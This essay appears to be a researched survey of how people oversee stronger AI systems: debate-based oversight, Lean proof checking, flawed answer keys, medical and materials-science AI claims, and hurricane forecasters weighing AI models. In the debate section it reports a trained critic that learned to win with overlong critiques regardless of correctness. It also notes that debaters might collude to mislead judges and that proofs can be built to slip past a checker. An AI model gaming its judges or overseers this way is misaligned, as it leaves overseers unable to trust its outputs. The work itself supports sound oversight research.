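*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. This is a weak comparison, because such a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. Otherwise the results were mixed.

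People seem to benefit somewhat from reading a debate between AIs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

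The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the participants who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing. Even a debate that left them guessing would have raised their score. Because there were only about 90 of them, their true accuracy afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Judges' confidence did help predict whether they were right, though. Across the debate experiments that Carro and colleagues pooled, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an overseer who relied only on those would have to hold in most cases.

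Among AI judges without planted beliefs in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic can agree or disagree with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so an overseer can get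 most of the benefit from one independent critique.

The size of the competence gap did not determine whether a critic helped the judge in these pairings. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, against 62.5% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still judged much better with a critic. The small model Qwen3-4B was closer to its debater, at 52% against 65% on coding problems, but gained nothing from one. Five pairings are few, but the result makes sense because a judge can be far worse at finding solutions and still run a counterexample that someone else has found.

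Debate probably does become less reliable eventually as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of varying strength judge debates and fitted curves to the results. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. At that gap, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even when it passed through models of intermediate strength. The estimated rate was lower still for stronger systems. On one set of questions, the judge's ability mattered most and the debaters' strength made little difference. The estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

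The format can matter more for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

Training systems to debate can reduce the exploitation of judges described earlier, but the debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the weaker judge stayed about as accurate as before. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won on almost every problem, right or wrong. The team had to cap critiques at 150 words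 or fewer. An overseer who finds longer objections more convincing can be misled in the same way.

### Differences the overseer can't perceive

Every method in this section depends on the overseer noticing some difference between good reasons and bad ones. Mahran (2026) states this limit formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If an evaluator can't tell two cases apart, any verdict that depends only on what the evaluator perceives must be the same for both.

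If a sound argument and a subtly flawed one look identical to the overseer, the overseer will accept both or reject both, however carefully they read. If the two kinds are equally common, the overseer will be right half the time. Asking the system for a longer explanation helps only if it reveals a difference the overseer can see. A critic can reveal one by producing a counterexample the overseer can run, but not by raising an equally opaque objection. The overseer can also use a tool that can tell the two kinds apart, such as a program that checks proofs.

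## Verifying the result itself

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors required searching through a huge number of candidates and reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm them with one long multiplication. With a check like this, an overseer who is much less capable than the system can accept a surprising output without knowing how confident the system was or how it found the answer.

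Most outputs are harder to check. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Output | How to check it | Effort | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | Multiply them | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| Proof in a formal language | Run a proof checker | Usually minutes or hours of computing | Whether the formal statement means what people think |
| Physics calculation | Repeat it by another method | Often as long as the original | Errors that both methods share |
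| New material | Make it and measure its structure | Days to weeks | Whether the sample is really the predicted material |
| Research idea | Carry it out | Weeks or more | Whether someone else would have made it work |
| Warning of future disease | Wait, or use a better test | Up to years | Whether an illness that appears later was already there |
| Advice to evacuate a city | Compare with what happened | Until the danger passes | What the other choice would have led to |

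### What a proof checker guarantees

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with new results on 372 mathematics problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

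About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A manuscript without such code needs a specialist to read it. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

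A Lean proof breaks an argument into small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor or from a model trained to please its raters.

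Someone can still present a proof misleadingly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs like those of a person who may be trying to cheat. Its strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator:

1. The overseer writes the theorem's statement in a file that the AI can't change.
2. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sealed-off environment, so that the code can't tamper with the rest of the computer.
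3. Outside that environment, comparator runs the finished proof through the kernel and confirms that it proves the overseer's statement.
4. Comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. An unfinished proof fails here, because Lean records each gap as an extra axiom.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, its developers fixed one that could have let a deliberately deceptive proof through, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

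The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By Friedman's strict standard, mathematicians don't know a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves. But relying on Lean takes much less trust than relying on the AI, because Lean is a single public program that others can examine and that applies the same rules to every proof. A mathematician may also want to understand why the theorem is true, but an overseer who only has to accept or reject it doesn't need to.

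### Whether the theorem means what people think

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement.

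A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the code defines a prime as any positive whole number that no larger number divides. Every positive whole number fits this definition, so 10 = 1 + 9 would count as a sum of two primes. Lean would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with actual primes.

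Even when a problem is stated correctly, a solution can pass verification without answering the intended question. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, describes a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The person who set it wants "true" or "false", but a solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof then passes because the two statements are trivially equivalent, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

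A person who knows Lean can usually read the statement easily, but not always. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. That reasoning fails for errors that make the theorem easier to prove, like the one in the Goldbach example.

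The code may also prove less than the paper claims. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

A more recent example is OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, while the six papers also include a claim that infinitely many exist. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim of infinitely many needs its own check.

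Lean can accept a theorem even when the written argument beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

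In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. In one place, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the code needs five and is therefore weaker. They say only that Lean hasn't confirmed the paper's version, not that it is wrong. An overseer can rely on the main theorem, but anyone reusing a step from the paper should check it separately.

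### When the answer key is wrong

Many checks compare an output with an existing answer. If the two differ, either may be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, the set of unpublished physics calculations, depended on experts correcting their own solutions after the model gave different answers.

Chandra and colleagues wanted answers that were easy to compare, so they asked for problems whose answers were simple to verify but hard to guess. Where the answer was a formula, they fixed the value of every quantity in it so that the model had to return numbers. This removed disputes about notation, but people still produced the reference numbers, and mistakes are easy to make on problems that typically take a world expert up to a day. After the runs, the team also found that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, and it changed the grading to allow for the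 different choices the models had made.

An overseer could catch some of the models' mistakes without redoing the calculation, by comparing the inputs and assumptions in the solution with those in the question. Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting data from a published paper, although the question specified different data. Two weaker models used formulas for a five-dimensional space in a problem about four dimensions.

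When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, that can be very weak evidence that the model is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists audited 250 benchmark questions, drawn from four benchmarks, for which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They blamed the question or its reference solution in 143 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in only 12, or 5%. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same number. In a fifth benchmark, a question asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two possible answers differ by a factor of four.

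A study with weaker models found almost the opposite. *Physics* (2025) describes a set of university-level problems whose answers had already been audited. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, sometimes agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Checkers independently worked out the answer in 157 of these cases and confirmed only six errors in the key, or 4%.

Much of the contrast can be explained by applying the formula for disagreements with many possible answers, with the answer key taking the place of the overseer. Suppose the key is right 95% of the time. A system that is 98% accurate will be right in 71% of its disagreements with the key, while one that is 70% accurate will be right in only 10%. If the key has passed an audit, the system is less likely to be right when they disagree.

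When a strong system contradicts a reference answer, someone should derive the answer again before overriding the system, because errors can survive in widely read material. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found a few errors in the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The researchers confirmed the errors and found no earlier public mention of any of them. Similarly, AlphaFold's models led crystallographers to correct a structure they had already finished.

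### Alarms that doctors first counted as false

In medicine, an AI's result is often checked against another test, which may detect a disease later than the AI does. Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a neural network to detect a weak heart from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They counted a heart as weak if an ultrasound scan showed its main chamber pumping out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. They trained the network on data from 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others.

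The network flagged 86.3% of the patients with a weak heart and 14.3% of those without one. If 8% of patients have a weak heart, it will flag about 69 sick patients and 132 healthy ones in every thousand, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

The team then followed patients whose scans had shown no such weakness. Those with a false alarm later developed it at about four times the rate of those the network had cleared (hazard ratio 4.1, plausible range 3.3 to 5.0). Some of the false alarms may therefore have been early detections, but the network may also have picked up general signs of poor health that make later heart trouble more likely. Four times a small risk can also still be small. If 2% of the cleared patients developed a weak heart over some period, about 8% of the falsely flagged ones would, and the other 92% of alarms would still look false.

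Doctors can resolve such disputes more quickly in breast screening, because they can look again at once. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme. For about 260,000 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system that raised an alert when the radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The system raised 3,959 alerts. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer.

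About one alert in 19 therefore led to a diagnosis. The rest have not all been proven false, because the radiologists dismissed 2,882 of them. Overall, the programme found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without, and it recalled slightly fewer women for further tests with AI. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In the Swedish trial reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim and colleagues (2024) used AI to select women who might still have cancer although radiologists had cleared their mammograms. MRI, a more sensitive test, found 36 cancers in 559 of these women, or 64 per thousand. An earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density alone had found about 16.5 per thousand. The comparison is rough because the trials screened different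 populations, but 64 per thousand is far too high a rate to be due to chance. Even so, 94% of the women the AI flagged had no cancer that MRI could find.

When an AI flags a patient whose first test was negative, a doctor who dismisses the alarm because of that result may be relying on the weaker test. But an overseer shouldn't wait indefinitely for alarms to come true, since some people who were healthy when flagged will eventually fall ill anyway. The fair comparison is between flagged and unflagged people with the same negative test, over a period fixed beforehand.

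### New materials that critics could not confirm

Later or better tests supported some of the outputs that had looked wrong in the medical cases, but closer inspection has counted against some outputs in materials science that had looked like discoveries.

Google DeepMind's system GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals. A crystal is stable if no mix of competing compounds has a lower energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million new structures and put forward about 380,000 of them as the most stable. The team used quantum-mechanical calculations to verify GNoME's predictions, and other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures in the laboratory.

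The calculations do check the neural network, but a calculated energy doesn't show that anyone can make the compound or that it would be useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Some were minor variations on known compounds, and many contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the structures that others had made. The two sides were partly judging different things, since a prediction of stability can be correct even if nobody needs the compound.

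The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products with X-rays. Software compared each X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target and chose a new recipe if the attempt had failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days.

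In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. They found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. The most common problem was disorder. Each element had its own fixed positions in the predicted crystals, but in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random. They concluded that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

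Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, conceded that a human could analyse the patterns better. But he maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply is a stronger defence of the robots' ability to run experiments than of the claim that the compounds were new. The critics showed that the X-ray evidence could not distinguish the predicted compounds from known ones, so passing this test was little evidence that a prediction was correct, though some predictions may still have been.

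The system also used its own software to determine whether each synthesis had succeeded, and both the predictions and the analysis started from ordered structures. A chemist who looked at the raw patterns with disorder in mind could find what the software had missed.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A research idea can persuade experts and still fail in practice. In an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from AI and some from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

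Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With only 43 projects, the final ranking is uncertain, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings is well supported.

The optimizer's curse may explain part of the fall, since the AI ideas came from a much larger pool that a program had ranked. Reviewers of a proposal also can't see the practical problems that appear once someone writes the code. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for research, lists ideas that weaken once implemented alongside generated code that runs without errors but carries out the wrong algorithm. In both cases the output passes an easy check that doesn't measure what matters.

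An overseer choosing among AI proposals should therefore discount high ratings and pay for small trials of several ideas before a full trial of one. A small trial can fail because of poor execution, so its result is better evidence about a proposal if the person running the trial has made similar ideas work before.

### Choosing a test that can tell insight from error

Before running a test, the overseer should write down what result would count against the output. For a proof, this means writing the formal statement first, so that the system can't substitute an easier one. For a medical alarm, it means naming the follow-up test and the date by which the disease should have appeared. Without this record, people can explain away any failure of an output they like, or keep asking for more tests of one they dislike.

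The test also has to give different results for an insight and an error. Suppose an AI proposes a new compound, and the chemist in charge thinks there is a 50% chance that it exists. Repeating the energy calculation takes an hour, and the result supports the compound 95% of the time if it exists and 80% if it doesn't. Making a sample and having a specialist analyse it takes a week, and the result supports the compound 90% of the time if it exists and 10% if it doesn't.

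If the calculation supports the compound, the chance that the compound exists rises only from 50% to 54%. Repeating the calculation with the same inputs would add almost nothing, since it would give the same answer. But if the calculation goes against the compound, the chance falls to 20%, which may be enough to drop it and save a week of work. So it makes sense to run the calculation first, as long as nobody treats a pass as confirmation. If both the calculation and the laboratory test support the compound, the chance rises to about 91%, assuming that the two tests err independently.

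Among tests whose results could change the decision, the most economical is therefore the one that takes the least money, effort and time, including the wait for the result. If the chemist would make the sample whatever the calculation showed, even an hour-long calculation isn't worth running.

Where possible, the result of a check should not depend on the system that produced the output. Lean's kernel meets this condition because it checks proofs the same way wherever they came from, provided that the overseer has checked the statement being proved. An MRI scan meets it if the radiologist who reads it doesn't know what the AI predicted, but the A-Lab's automated analysis did not meet it.

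Sometimes there are too many samples for people to analyse, so only the system can run the test. The overseer can then mix in unmarked samples with known answers. For a laboratory like the A-Lab, these could be disordered versions of familiar compounds. If the software reports them as new ordered materials, the overseer should not accept its other claimed discoveries until a person has examined the raw measurements.

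## Choosing to follow, override or hold

After estimating the chance p that a surprising output is right, an overseer has to decide what to do about it. The decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost threshold

Let F be the cost of following a wrong output and O the cost of overriding a right one. In a two-way choice, following has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and overriding has an expected loss of pO. Overriding is better when pO is less than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

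p < F/(F + O).

If a wrong output and an unnecessary override do equal damage, the threshold is 50%, and an overseer who puts p at 96% should follow. If a wrong output does 100 units of damage and an unnecessary override does 1, the threshold rises to 99%, and an overseer with the same estimate should override. In 100 such cases, the overseer would reject 96 right answers, doing 96 units of damage, but would prevent 400 units by rejecting the four wrong ones.

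When one mistake is this much worse than the other, the decision depends on differences in p that few overseers can measure. An overseer should override if p is 98.5% and follow if it is 99.5%, but it takes about 300 cases without an error to support a claim that p is at least 99%. An overseer whose plausible range for p includes the threshold has a good reason to look for more evidence.

Overseers can also misjudge how bad each kind of error is. If a hospital blames doctors for following a wrong recommendation but not for rejecting a right one, its doctors will act as if F were larger than it is for the patient. It helps to agree on the ratio between the two harms before a dispute arises. The city in the earlier flood example has in effect done this by evacuating when the chance of flooding is above 10%, a rule that makes sense if failing to evacuate before a flood is nine times as bad as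 evacuating when no flood comes.

The formula assumes that the overseer is right whenever the system is wrong. If the overseer is right in only a share s of those cases, and their answer otherwise does as much harm as the system's, the threshold falls to sF/(sF + O). On the very hard research problem in the earlier table, the system was right in 38% of disagreements and the overseer in 6%, so the overseer was right in about one in ten of the disagreements where the system was wrong. If F and O are equal, the threshold is about 9%, well below the system's 38%.

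### When a check is worth its cost

The overseer can also hold, run a check, and then follow the output if it passes or override it if it fails. Suppose a check costs 0.2 units, catches 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones. With p at 96%, F at 100 and O at 1, the expected loss from holding is

0.2 + (0.04 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.96 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.65.

The three terms are the losses from running the check, from the wrong outputs it misses and from the right outputs it rejects. Holding is best here because it would lose less than following (4.0) or overriding (0.96). Changing just one of the numbers can make another option best.

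| Change | Follow | Override | Hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.96 | 0.65 | Hold |
| The check costs 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 1.05 | Override |
| The check catches only 80% of wrong outputs | 4.0 | 0.96 | 1.05 | Override |
| p is 90% | 10.0 | 0.90 | 1.25 | Override |
| p is 99.8% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.27 | Follow |
| F is 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.25 | Follow |

The check is useful when p is 96% because a pass raises the chance that the system is right to 99.6%, above the 99% threshold, and a failure lowers it to 57%. When p is 90%, a pass raises it only to 98.8%, so the overseer would override either way and the check is wasted. With the original costs and check, holding is best when p is between about 93% and 99.7%.

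Delay can cost something too. If every hour of waiting costs another 0.1 units, this check stops paying after about three hours.

### Reversible steps, partial action and safe defaults

Being able to undo a decision reduces the loss from getting it wrong, provided that someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose people notice 90% of wrong outputs early enough to limit the loss to 2 units, while the rest still lose 100. The average loss F falls from 100 to 11.8, and the threshold for following falls from 99% to 92%. An overseer whose p is 96% and who has no check available should now follow instead of overriding. If the check is available, holding is still slightly better.

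An override can be irreversible as well. A surgeon who turns down a donor organ because the matching system's recommendation looked odd can't get it back the next day. Holding doesn't keep the option open either, since the organ deteriorates.

Partial action is often better than either following or overriding. In the flood example, the system's answers supported two estimates, 5% and 13.4%. Suppose a full evacuation costs 1 unit and a flood without one costs 10. Suppose also that moving only the hospital and the nursing homes costs 0.2 and avoids 6 of the 10 units.

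| Chance of flooding | Do nothing | Move the most vulnerable | Evacuate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 13.4% | 1.34 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Moving the most vulnerable is the best choice at either estimate, so the overseer can act without finding out which is right. It remains the best choice for any chance between about 3% and 20%.

The harm done by a hold depends on what happens by default while someone checks the recommendation. A factory robot that stops during a check loses a little production. A patient with sepsis whose blood pressure is falling may die while the doctor waits for a second opinion on an unusual dose. The doctor can often give a usual dose at once, watch the response and keep checking the recommendation. If waiting did 2 units of harm in the first example, holding would do 2.65 units of harm and overriding would be much better. Doing nothing should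 be scrutinized like any other option, because it can cause losses even if nobody chose them.

### How hurricane forecasters combine models

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) make graded decisions like these every six hours while a storm is active. They publish forecasts of the storm's position and strongest winds for eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. They oversee many models and don't have to accept or reject any outright, because the official track can run between two models' tracks.

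*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses computer models in its forecasts. Physics-based models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Most finish too late for the current forecast, so the NHC takes each model's previous run and shifts it to match where the storm is now. Consensus models then combine the results. The simplest take an average, while the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct the models' known biases.

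Blending forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. Suppose one model's track error in a given direction has a standard deviation of 70 nautical miles and another's has 100, and neither is biased. If the errors are independent, the best blend gives the better model 67% of the weight and has an error of 57 miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better model should get 82% of the weight, and the blend's error is 68 miles, only slightly below 70. At a correlation of 0.7, the weaker model adds nothing. A plain average can be worse than using the better model alone. At a correlation of 0.5, its error is 74 miles.

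According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which is a reason to keep blending them. But they are not fully independent, because the AI models trained on a baseline that physics-based models built, as Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, pointed out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

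The NHC began using AI models in its operations in June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus models in 2026. The table compares DeepMind's model with the official forecast. The 2025 results come from Cangialosi and colleagues, and the 2026 results from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

| Storms | Track | Strength |
|---|---|---|
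| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better at 12 to 72 hours | NHC better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better at 48 to 120 hours | NHC among the best at all times; DeepMind the best single model only up to 48 hours |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, through September 6 | DeepMind up to 30% better, at five days | About equal |

The 2025 comparison leaves out the season's first storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The 2026 figures are preliminary. For tracks in 2025, the official forecast no longer beat every individual model, although Hogsett says in the Q&A that it does.

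The forecasters could usually see DeepMind's output before they published, so their forecasts were not independent of it. Copying it would have reduced the average error of their track forecasts in 2026. They may have given it too little weight, as one would expect with such a new model. But they care about more than average error, and they had less reason to defer to the model on storm strength.

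A model worth following on one question may be useless on another. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but Local 10 reports that it did worse on strength than a simple forecast from historical averages, because it vastly underestimated how strong storms would become. A model's good record may also not hold for storms outside the range it was trained on.

### What forecasters did when the models disagreed

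For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower storm striking Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models forecast a stronger, faster one striking Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. On the morning of October 7, the NHC moved its track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). The NHC also issued watches for parts of the coast.

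The models still disagreed early the next day. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) kept the track close to the previous one and relied on DeepMind and HCCA. The forecaster explained that these two had been the best track guidance of the year. He relied on their record because nobody could check the forecasts themselves until the storm arrived.

Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, about 40 hours later, with winds of 105 miles per hour. Interpolating between the positions in that discussion puts landfall near the Alabama-Florida border, roughly 60 nautical miles too far west but within about two hours of the right time. The forecasters had to draw one track, but they could warn people along a much longer stretch of coast. The hurricane warning covered Destin, running from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the far side of Panama City, Florida, and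 the storm surge warning extended west to the mouth of the Mississippi River.

Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports the company HurriLab's analysis of the models' forecasts. The European and American physics-based systems had track errors more than double the five-year average and predicted landfall at least a day too late. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and its predicted location was the closest. Hogsett, who runs HurriLab, previously led the introduction of AI models at the NHC, so he isn't a disinterested judge, but the landfall itself is not in dispute.

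Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told NPR that the forecasters' blend predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) also quotes meteorologists who are uneasy because they don't know why the model gets a forecast right. To give the model more weight, the NHC needed separate records of its track and strength forecasts over many storms, but not an explanation of why those forecasts were right.

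Forecasters have also backed forecasts that would have looked extreme a few years ago. In October 2025, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, the NHC predicted that it would reach western Jamaica five days later as a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 125 knots. It struck as a Category 5 hurricane with winds of 160 knots. Hogsett says AI models predicted the likely track and strength very early. But the forecasters did more than copy the models, as their forecasts of Melissa's strength beat every model up to 96 hours ahead, Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. The official track forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles.

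### Waiting for the next run

A new run of the models arrives every few hours, so a forecaster can hold by making a small change now and a larger one later if the next run shows the same thing. In July 2026, DeepMind's average track for a depression in the Gulf stopped after 72 hours, which suggested that most of its simulations showed the storm dying out by then. The National Hurricane Center slightly lowered its forecast of the storm's later strength and said further changes might follow.

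Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows both the benefit and the drawback of such caution. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors for Lowell than any other model or the official forecast. But its predictions for the storm's closest approach to the islands jumped back and forth before settling farther east, while the NHC moved its forecast east gradually. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the figures, judged that the NHC had found the right track for the closest approach faster.

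According to Local 10, the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. That can be sensible, because a county that calls off an evacuation and orders it again six hours later may be worse off than if it had followed a slightly less accurate forecast. Averaging over recent runs can also make the forecast more accurate if the jumps between runs are mostly noise, but if they reflect new information, such as fresh aircraft measurements, averaging delays the update.

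Waiting uses up lead time. The NHC issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before the danger arrives, so holding for one six-hour cycle takes a sixth of the time people have to leave. Better models ease this trade-off. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. An official can use the extra day to act earlier on evidence of the same quality, or act at the same time as before on better evidence.

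Sometimes forecasters can collect the missing evidence themselves. In September 2025, the models disagreed about the path of the storm that became Imelda, partly because Hurricane Humberto was close enough to affect it. According to Reinhart, the NHC sent a research jet around both storms on the same flight for the first time, to get more measurements into the models. The flights were aimed at the question that divided the models, which another run on the old data would not have addressed. Early official forecasts brought Imelda closer to the southeastern United States than it eventually came, but they never predicted a landfall there. Reinhart doesn't say how much the flights improved the later forecasts.

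### A rule fixed in advance

Pilots about to collide cannot put off deciding whether to follow an automated instruction. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest. Roughly 15 to 35 seconds before that point, it issues an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate over a data link to give the crews opposite instructions. TCAS is conventional software, not trained on examples, but its users face the same choice as anyone overseeing a system with better information and faster reactions than their own.

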